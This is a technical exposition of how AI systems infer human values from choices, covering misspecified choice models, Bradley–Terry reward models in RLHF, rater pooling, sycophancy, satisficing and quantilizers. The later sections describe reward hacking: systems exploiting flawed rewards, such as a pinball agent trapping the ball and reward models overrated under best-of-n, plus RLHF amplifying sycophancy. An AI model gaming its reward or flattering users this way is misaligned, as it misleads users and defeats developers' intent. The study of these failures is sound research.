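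Their second theorem is more hopeful. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as θ changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Each choice then favours one region of θ, and the fit gets steadily worse with distance from it. Averaged over the records the person might produce, the error satisfies

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

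The KL divergence is computed only at the true θ and averaged over the situations the person meets. A model can therefore be badly wrong about people with a different θ, or about situations that never arise, without weakening the bound.

The printed proof is flawed because it treats one average over the person's choices as a KL divergence when it need not be one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. No θ can fit the choices better than the person's real probabilities do, so moving from the true θ to the inferred one can raise the average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence at the true θ. Strong log-concavity means this move raises it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two. Together, these give the bound, and only the assumed model has to be log-concave.

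To see how useful the bound is, let θ be the commuter's preference for the train over the bus, known to lie between −3 and 3. For softmax choice with β = 1, c is then about 0.045. If the true preference is 1, the model predicts that the commuter takes the train on 73% of mornings.

| Share of mornings by train | KL divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.016 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
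| 30% (the habitual bus passenger) | 0.40 | 4.2 | 1.85 |

In the first case, the bound guarantees that the inferred preference has the right sign. In the second case it adds no information, because every estimate between −3 and 3 is within 4 units of the truth anyway.

Log-concavity can fail even for ordinary softmax choice when the choices are sequences of actions. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An upward move is therefore evidence for both low and high θ, and a slight error in the model might shift the estimate from low to high, or the reverse. In the follow-up, Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues barely examine how often log-concavity holds, and that they assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

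That assumption explains much of the disagreement about discounting. In the course example, the analyst went wrong by combining a huge cost this year with a huge reward next year. If the analyst already knows that the course costs 1 unit of effort this year, only next year's reward is uncertain. Its true value is 2.22, and an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 will infer 2.20. A machine that plans with the correct factor will then value the course at 0.98 instead of 1.

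Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (gap between the two factors) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − person's factor))

The limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the limit is 500. In the example of the habitual bus passenger, a divergence of 0.40 was enough to reverse the preference.

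### Tests with simulated and real people

Experiments by Hong and colleagues were more encouraging than these limits suggest. In three 8-by-4 grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this chance and set off for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and too readily stopped at the nearer square. An analyst inferred the goal's value by assuming unbiased softmax choice. As the biases grew stronger, the error in the inferred value rose less than in proportion to the KL divergence, and small divergences never caused large errors.

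The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal player as the assumed model, then gradually mixed in more of the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the model came closer to human behaviour.

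This does not show that every better model of people gives better rewards. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, but a psychologist may improve one by correcting details unrelated to values, such as the commuters' window seats. A smaller divergence lowers the limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. The analyst also had to infer only one number in all these tests.

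### Why a wrong β still does harm

The theorem that a wrong β is harmless assumes unlimited data and lets the analyst infer rewards of any size. Neither condition held in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, so their finding that overestimating β raised regret sharply does not contradict the theorem. Their learner had only five pieces of feedback, so a single mistake could mislead it, and it considered only reward functions of one fixed size.

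Fixing the size of the weights can cause harm even with unlimited data. Suppose a tenant values a unit of quiet at 0.8 and a unit of space at 0.6, and chooses by softmax with β = 1. In half of the tenant's choices, one flat is a unit quieter than the other, and in the rest, one is a unit larger. The analyst considers only pairs of weights whose squares sum to 1, as the true ones do. The table shows the pair with the highest likelihood for each assumed β.

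| Assumed β | Weight on quiet | Weight on space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

If the weights could be any size, the analyst would correct for β = 3 by dividing both by 3. Because their size is fixed, the best fit instead exaggerates the tenant's taste for quiet. A machine using these weights would choose one more unit of quiet over two more of space, at a loss of 0.4. Assuming β = 0.5 barely changes the balance between the weights. In this example, overestimating β therefore does more harm than underestimating it, as in the experiments, even though the data are unlimited and every choice follows the softmax rule.

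The theorem also assumes that β is the same in every situation. If a person is noisier in some situations, they still choose their best actions most often, so softmax inference with unrestricted rewards still finds the best plans. But it will underestimate how much the person cares in the noisier situations, so it may rank the other plans wrongly.

### People who are still learning

These theorems all assume that the way a person chooses stays the same, but people often choose while they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender sees which films the viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoys them. The paper works out what such an observer can infer about two kinds of learner.

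The first kind is a no-regret learner, whose average regret, the loss per choice compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn to choose well for such a learner by assuming that whatever the learner chose last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's.

Even when a person learns to make good choices, an observer may not learn how much they value the alternatives, which a machine would need to know if their favourite became unavailable. Someone who watches only thrillers might like every genre equally or find all the others worthless, and in both cases they have no regret. Whatever method the observer uses, there is a learner for whom the observer's estimates of the rewards never improve.

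The second kind of learner chooses by softmax according to their current estimates, which gradually approach the true rewards. This person keeps trying worse options now and then, and the frequencies reveal how much worse they are. The observer records the share of choices p(a) that each option a has received so far and estimates

reward of a = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options) + a constant

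A viewer's early mistakes have less effect on their average choices as they watch more films. Suppose that a viewer has β = 1 and that the errors in their estimates add up to at most √T over T films. Their average probability of picking a thriller is then within 5 percentage points of its eventual value after 100 films, and within 0.5 points after 10,000. The observer also has to allow for chance in which films the viewer actually picked. The guarantee is weak for options that the viewer picks very rarely.

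*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that the observer's average error in the rewards shrinks towards zero for this kind of learner. It does not show how quickly the observer's choices improve. The observer has to know β and correctly assume that the person's estimates are improving.

Neither guarantee covers the satisficer. A satisficer who views the flats in random order loses an average of 1.33 units per choice, and the loss never shrinks because they have no reason to change. A machine that copied their last choice would lose just as much.

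## Pairwise comparisons used to train language models

Pairwise comparisons are one of the main sources of evidence about what people want from a chatbot. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for each answer. They choose the reward model's parameters to maximise the likelihood of the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

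The reward model then trains the chatbot, with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of giving answer y becomes

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(λ · r(y))

where λ sets how hard the training pushes towards high reward. If λ is 50, a reward gap of only 0.1 between two answers multiplies their odds by 148, so small errors in the reward can matter a great deal. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model, but as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

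### What pooling does when raters disagree

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan is any good. Developers ask three types of rater to compare a blunt answer, a balanced one and a flattering one, and every rater always picks the answer they prefer.

| Type of rater | Share | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55% | blunt, balanced, flattering |
| Gentle | 30% | balanced, flattering, blunt |
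| Moderate | 15% | balanced, blunt, flattering |

Raters choose the blunt answer over the balanced one 55% of the time and over the flattering one 70% of the time. They always choose the balanced answer over the flattering one. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.90 for balanced, 1.58 for blunt and 0 for flattering. The reward model therefore scores the balanced answer above the blunt one, although most raters prefer the blunt one.

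This happens because the fitted reward follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against an answer drawn at random from the candidates (a draw against itself counts as half a win). Here it is 65% for balanced, 58% for blunt and 27% for flattering. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

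average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda count of y

The left side is the fitted model's predicted win rate for y against a random candidate z. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

A Borda count depends on which answers the developers compare. The blunt answer would beat the balanced one by 0.20 if the flattering answer were left out, but when it is included, the blunt answer comes first only if flattering answers make up less than one in seven of the candidates. A chatbot that happens to draft many versions of the flattering answer can therefore change which of the other two it learns to give, even if raters' opinions stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives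 near-duplicate answers less weight, though someone has to decide which answers count as near-duplicates.

Many developers keep only the majority's preference for each pair before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority, which is called the Copeland rule, and the blunt answer ranks first.

Which answer is better on average depends on how strongly the raters feel, which these comparisons don't record. If every rater loses 1 unit when given whichever of the blunt and balanced answers they like less, blunt is better by 0.10 on average. If the gentle raters lose 3 units from a blunt answer and everyone else still loses 1, balanced is better by 0.50. If instead only the direct raters lose 3 units, from a balanced answer, blunt is better by 1.20. All three populations produce the same comparisons, so neither way of pooling is reliably safer.

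When raters choose by softmax, how often they pick an answer depends on how strongly they prefer it, but pooling their choices can still hide the strength of their preferences. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 4, all with β = 1. A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, although B is better by 0.5 units on average. This happens because raters can't choose B more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it.

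Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, when utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best achievable average utility can exceed the average obtained with the Bradley–Terry reward by a factor that grows at least in proportion to β. More reliable raters (higher β) thus make the worst case worse, presumably because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how common each type of rater is.

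Real reward models can't set each answer's reward independently, because the same parameters have to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the fitted reward can therefore rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater, because the parameters that best fit the remaining comparisons get that pair wrong.

### When no single reward fits

Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally common types of rater rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these rates, the Bradley–Terry model would have to set A's reward 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's and C's 0.69 above A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although each rater has a definite favourite.

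Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a single reward function can reproduce all the comparisons if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of answers. The log-odds of a comparison are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose the first answer. In the example, the log-odds sum to 2.08.

Passing the test doesn't mean the reward measures anyone's values. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model can always represent the comparisons if winning and losing answers are generated independently. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A developer can create such data by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. An answer that makes up 20%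 of the strong model's output and 5% of the weak model's gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, even though no rater has looked at it.

A reward model that treats some different answers as identical will hide some of the cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the reward model's excess error into the information lost by treating those answers as identical and the disagreement that no single reward can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can expose more of the second. In their experiments, which included real preference data, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, though, a more detailed model's total error would be no higher than a less detailed one's, because it could assign the same rewards.

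Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that no single reward fits the pooled votes exactly, but the misfit is only about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for chance. The test ranks whole language models, averaged over many prompts, so cycles among the answers to one prompt could be larger or smaller.

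### Differences that raters do not notice

The Arena cycles may come from pooling people with different tastes, as Xing acknowledges. But even raters who agree completely can produce cycles if some differences are easier to notice than others. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing y over z = default + β × (R(y) − R(z))

where R is the reward each answer would get after careful thought. Both β and the default can vary from pair to pair. A low β means that the raters barely notice the difference, and the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer shown.

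An even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters miss. The Bradley–Terry model always assumes that they are about equally good. Xing gives an example in which this assumption reverses a ranking, shown here with specific numbers. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults.

| Pair | True difference | β for this pair | Better answer wins |
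|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the pairs come up equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, because raters prefer B to C so often that B's Borda count exceeds A's. A chatbot that gave the highest-reward answer would choose B, with a regret of 1. Keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair would have avoided this error, but it caused one in the example of the gentle raters who hated blunt answers.

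More data won't fix this ranking. Even when β is known, inattention increases the number of comparisons needed. To identify the direction of a 1-unit difference correctly at least 95% of the time, any method needs at least 4 comparisons if β is 1, but at least 325 if β is 0.1.

Some biases produce no cycles in the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters may favour longer answers, or confident ones that are wrong. Suppose raters treat confidence as worth 1 extra unit of reward. A confident wrong answer with a true reward of 1 then gets a fitted reward of 2 and beats a hesitant correct answer worth 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly. Xing proves that if the analyst may assume any default for each pair, every reward function fits every set of comparisons. This result has the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, with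 the default in place of the planner.

### A bias towards agreement that the reward reverses

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when raters' comparisons will make sycophancy worse. They measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds that an answer agreeing with the user beats one correcting them. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, this equals the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer. An appendix gives a counterexample for when that model is wrong.

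A chatbot has four possible answers to a user with a false belief. Answers a and b agree with the user, and the chatbot gives them 10% and 50% of the time. Answers c and d correct the user, and it gives them 30% and 10% of the time. The table covers the comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

| Pair | Share of these comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
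| a and c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a and d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b and c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b and d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 |
| Average | | 48.4% | 0.32 |

(In the two remaining pairs, a beats b 49.1% of the time and c beats d 5.6% of the time.)

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32. But the fitted rewards are −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d, so the average reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Training with λ = 1 would reduce the chatbot's agreement rate from 60% to about 58%.

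The table's last row explains the reversal. Agreeing answers win only 48.4% of these comparisons, and the fitted model has to reproduce that overall rate. Shapira and colleagues' measure, which averages log-odds, is positive only because b almost always beats d. That near-certain win has very large log-odds, but each time b beats d it adds just one to the count of wins.

Counting wins isn't a reliable way to compare average rewards either. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and 80% of agreeing answers beat any correcting answer 70% of the time, while the other 20% win only 3% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.02 lower than that of correcting answers.

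Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias in log-odds guarantees a reward gap in the same direction if the bias is still strong enough after they subtract an allowance for the model's error. In the four-answer example the allowance is about 8.8, so the guarantee is useless there. They chose the example's numbers to prove a point, and nothing suggests that real comparisons often look like this.

Their experiments found the more familiar problem in public reward models, which gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections for 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. But the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so some of the difference in reward may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

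### Preferences about what comes next

So far the raters have judged complete answers. When they judge part of a longer task or conversation, the usual choice model adds up the rewards within the part they saw. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In their regret-based model, a rater compares how much each piece of behaviour gives up relative to the best possible behaviour. (This is regret about the behaviour on show, not about a machine's use of an inferred reward.)

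Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. One assistant guesses and gives an answer worth 2 units, which ends the conversation. Another asks a clarifying question, which takes 1 unit of effort from the user but allows a reply worth 5. A rater sees only the first turn of each.

| Assistant's first turn | Reward so far | Best possible total | Given up relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
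| Asks a question | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that 95% of raters will choose the guess, while the regret-based model predicts that 88% will choose the question. If 88% do choose the question, an analyst who assumes summed reward will conclude that asking a question is in itself 2 units better than giving a useful answer. A chatbot trained on that reward might ask questions even when the request is clear.

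The regret-based model also has a weakness, because the user may not get the best possible continuation. If the trained assistant can follow its question only with a reply worth 1, the user ends up with 0 units instead of the 2 from the guess. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) warns of this kind of mismatch and reports a study with human participants in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences about its behaviour. A correct choice model would therefore need to include what raters expect the system to do next.

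### A system that satisfices

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) cites Simon's satisficing as a reason to change how a language model uses its rewards. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. SITAlign works while the model generates text and requires no retraining.

They chose a threshold for harmlessness by experiment. Their harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. They argue that raising the score above −12 adds little.

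For each candidate next word (strictly, a word or part of one), SITAlign estimates the score that the finished answer would get on each reward, by letting a baseline model complete it. It then chooses the word with probability

P(word) ∝ P_base(word) · exp((Q₁ + w₂ · Q₂ + …) / c)

where Q₁ is the estimated helpfulness, Q₂ is the estimated harmlessness, and c sets how closely the method keeps to the baseline. The weight w₂ comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers. It is zero if the answers would meet the threshold anyway, and rises if they would not. Computing the exact weight for every word would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation.

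*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* bounds the resulting loss in two parts:

loss with the exact weights ≤ α · D(best ‖ starting) − c · h

further loss from approximating the weights ≤ Λ · (c · L₁ · L₂ + largest threshold)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best possible model and the starting one, α is another penalty on departing from the starting model, and h measures how far SITAlign's word choices depart from the baseline's. Λ is the maximum size of the weights, and L₁ and L₂ limit how sharply two functions in the calculation can change. The loss is in a combined score that adds helpfulness to the weighted margin over each threshold. Neither bound guarantees that an answer meets its thresholds.

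The thresholds apply only to average scores. A model that gave answers scoring −4 half the time and −20 the other half would meet a threshold of −12, although Simon's satisficer would reject every answer that scored −20.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts about safety, SITAlign beat an earlier method by 22.3% in "GPT-4 win-tie rate" for helpfulness. This is the share of prompts on which GPT-4, standing in for a human judge, rated the method's answer at least as helpful as the baseline model's. It is unclear from the paper's text whether 22.3% means percentage points or a relative increase. SITAlign had to keep its win-tie rate for harmlessness at 50%, and the earlier method, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards, scored higher on that measure. SITAlign's own formula is also a weighted sum, so part of its advantage in helpfulness may come from putting less weight on harmlessness.

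SITAlign makes the system satisfice. It does not infer anyone's values from satisficing choices, and it uses its reward models as given, so any errors in how developers interpreted the raters carry over.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to fit a satisficing or threshold model to raters. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models a chooser who has not yet reached a target and must decide whether to keep exploring, but it concerns repeated choices with uncertain payoffs. In Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, another training method that Raheja and Pochhi describe, raters judge only whether a single answer is good or bad. A satisficing model would suit such labels, since a rater could call an answer good when it reaches their aspiration level, but the method's formula comes from prospect theory.

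Pairwise comparisons could at least show whether raters satisfice, if developers recorded the order in which the answers were shown. When both answers are good enough, a satisficer would always pick the first, while a rater who found them equally good and chose at random would pick it half the time. As with the tenant's flats, the choices would still not reveal which answer was better.

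## Optimising the inferred reward: when the weaker model does less harm

Suppose a customer buys rugs for several rooms of the same size. A rug of x square metres gives them x units of utility up to size 10, and 20 − x above that, because they have to fold a larger one under the furniture. The local shop stocks some of the sizes from 3 to 9, in whole square metres, and always has at least one of size 5 or more. The customer is a maximiser and takes the largest rug in stock on every visit. A machine then has to buy the next rug from a warehouse that sells every size from 3 to 20.

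One analyst correctly assumes that the customer is a maximiser and extrapolates the pattern "larger is better". A machine using this reward function buys size 20, which is worth nothing. Another analyst assumes that the customer is a satisficer who accepts anything from size 5 up. If each visit offers three acceptable rugs in random order, a satisficer takes the largest only a third of the time, so buying the largest rug on all ten visits is 59,049 times as probable under the maximiser model. Yet a machine that uses the satisficer model and picks at random among the acceptable rugs gets 5.6 units on average.

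For a designer who cares about results, the best model is therefore the one whose errors do the least harm after optimisation. That harm depends on both the model and how the machine turns a reward function into a choice, as the table shows. The table assumes that the customer has bought every size from 5 to 9 at least once.

| Choice model | What the machine buys | Utility, sizes up to 20 on sale | Utility, sizes up to 10 on sale |
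|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | the largest rug | 0 | 10 |
| Satisficer | any acceptable rug, at random | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Satisficer | the largest acceptable rug | 0 | 10 |
| Satisficer | the smallest acceptable rug | 5 | 5 |
| Satisficer | a size the customer has bought, at random | 7 | 7 |
| Maximiser | the largest size the customer has bought | 9 | 9 |

If the machine must use one of the first two rows, the satisficer model is better on average when the chance of meeting rugs above size 10 is more than 31%. But this advantage comes entirely from how the machine breaks ties. If it breaks them by picking the largest acceptable rug, the satisficer model does exactly as badly as the maximiser model.

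The original mistake about size 20 came from a separate assumption that reward keeps rising with size, not from the maximiser model, which implies only that the customer prefers 9 to 8, 8 to 7 and so on. A machine that keeps the correct choice model and avoids sizes the customer has never bought gets 9 units in both cases, more than a random pick under the satisficer model ever averages.

Picking at random from everything acceptable also becomes worse as the warehouse adds extreme options. If it sold rugs up to size 40, and their value kept falling, the random pick would average −3.3. Staying with familiar sizes avoids this, but if the customer really did prefer ever larger rugs, a machine that stopped at size 9 would give up 11 units.

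### A system that settles for good enough

A machine can satisfice regardless of which choice model produced its reward function, as SITAlign does when it holds a language model's harmlessness score above a threshold. But a threshold only partly determines what the machine does. Sixteen of the warehouse's rugs meet a threshold of 5, and which one the machine buys depends on where it starts looking. The threshold doesn't limit side effects either. The machine meets it by buying a rug of size 7, whether or not it also spends the customer's savings on furniture. A designer who wants the machine to do no more than necessary has to define "necessary" separately.

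An agent could also meet a threshold by building a maximiser to do so. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this objection and summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, which might avoid it. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by inferred reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

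A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If some actions have costs that the reward function leaves out, then

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost of the base distribution

Suppose that 99.9% of purchases by people with similar rooms are rugs of sizes 5 to 9, in equal shares, and the other 0.1% are size-20 rugs bought by mistake. The inferred reward is again "larger is better".

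| Fraction kept, q | Chance of buying size 20 | Average inferred reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 0.1% | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.11 | 8.91 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.10 | 8.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 20.00 | 0 |

The true utility rises and then falls sharply, while the inferred reward rises throughout. Over the recorded purchases, the inferred reward is too high by only 0.02 units on average, but maximising it leads to a regret of 10.

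Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Carey treats true utility as the stated reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that people's own behaviour has an average hidden loss of at most k. The answer depends on how large the hidden part can be for any one action:

- If hidden losses can be any size but hidden gains cannot, some quantilizer has the best guarantee. With no hidden gains at all, its average true utility is at least its average stated reward minus k/q.
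- If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the stated reward or copying people, depending on the numbers.
- If neither has a limit, only copying people has any guarantee.

Hidden gains matter because a quantilizer may discard them. Suppose size 5 has a hidden benefit of 4 units and the other four sizes each have a hidden cost of 1. For people who buy all five sizes equally often, these hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer that keeps only the two largest sizes excludes size 5, so it always incurs the hidden cost.

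*When to use quantilization* argues that an AI system acting freely in the world could do enormous unseen good or harm, so neither limit is realistic and only imitation is safe in theory. It leaves open whether narrower tasks that are still valuable meet the conditions. It also warns against maximising a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, because such a system can still settle on a single action, which may do unlimited hidden harm.

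Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In the first, a car had to cross a hill but was rewarded for how far right it was, and a trained maximiser stayed on the slope instead of driving to the finish. In the second, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation with the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantees applied only to pinball.

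Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Ten separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so were very rare in the base distribution. This protection depends on the quality of the base distribution and weakens as q gets smaller.

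### How learned rewards fail under pressure

Similar patterns appear when developers optimise learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that raters saw and still lead to large regret, because optimisation selects the answers the model overrates. The size of the errors matters less than which answers they affect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

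The simplest way to optimise a reward model is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so it obeys the same bound on hidden costs as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, raised n to 512 on three sets of reasoning questions. They compared the reward model with a rule that ignored its scores and chose the most typical answer. An answer counted as typical if a second network, trained on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity, predicted it accurately. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

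| Questions | Reward model | Typicality only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The second network had seen only answers to GSM8K questions, and combining the two signals worked best on that set. On the other two sets, adding the reward model's scores made the typicality rule worse. This is good evidence that a cruder signal can be safer to optimise, at least for the small language model and reward model in the experiment. But every question in the three sets has a correct answer, and typical answers may often be correct. The rule might do worse when the best answer is unusual.

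In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied training rather than selection. They trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a weaker language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different developer also graded the model on separate test questions. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's rose to 72%. In the main science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in a judge's scores could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without making it fall.

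When the researchers dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, the science score still fell, but only to about 53%. The peak scores were about the same either way. Averaged over many steps, dropping criteria doesn't change the direction of the training signal. Yang and colleagues suggest that it works by making any single criterion an unreliable target, though they don't claim to have shown this.

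Softer selection helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a system that generated 75 candidate actions and sampled one using a softmax over their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. The paper reports a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations under every type of scoring error.

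A designer might hope to increase optimisation until the true reward peaks and then stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding that point from a sample of answers with known true rewards. In one test, the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, and a softer selection rule tuned this way gained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

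The method relies on a theorem that, as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction once. The theorem is false as stated, because it puts no limit on how true quality varies with the reward model's score. Suppose answers are good if their score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-3 returns a good answer 41% of the time. The rate falls to 16% for best-of-15, rises to 70% for best-of-256, and then falls again. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, a designer who stops at the first peak may miss a better one.

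### The price of a deliberate error

Deliberately using a wrong choice model throws away information. When the warehouse sells nothing above size 10, the customer loses an average of 2.5 units per rug under the satisficer model, because the machine ignores clear evidence that they prefer size 9 to size 5. If their utility kept rising up to size 20, a randomly chosen acceptable rug would average size 12.5, and they would lose 7.5 units.

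The error may also be harmful. Suppose any rug smaller than size 8 leaves a loose floorboard uncovered, which lowers the rug's value by 20 units, though having no rug is worse still. The customer still takes the largest rug in stock, so the purchases look the same. A machine that picks at random from the sizes they have bought now averages −5 units, while one that picks the largest of them still gets 9. Under the satisficer model, size 5 counted as good enough only because the customer sometimes had no better option.

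To pick the right error, a designer needs to know something the purchases don't reveal, such as that oversized rugs are a nuisance. A designer who knows that could put that fact directly into the reward function and keep the better choice model. The designer also can't count on a small deliberate error having a small effect, since Skalse and Abate proved that tiny errors in a choice model can greatly distort the inferred reward.

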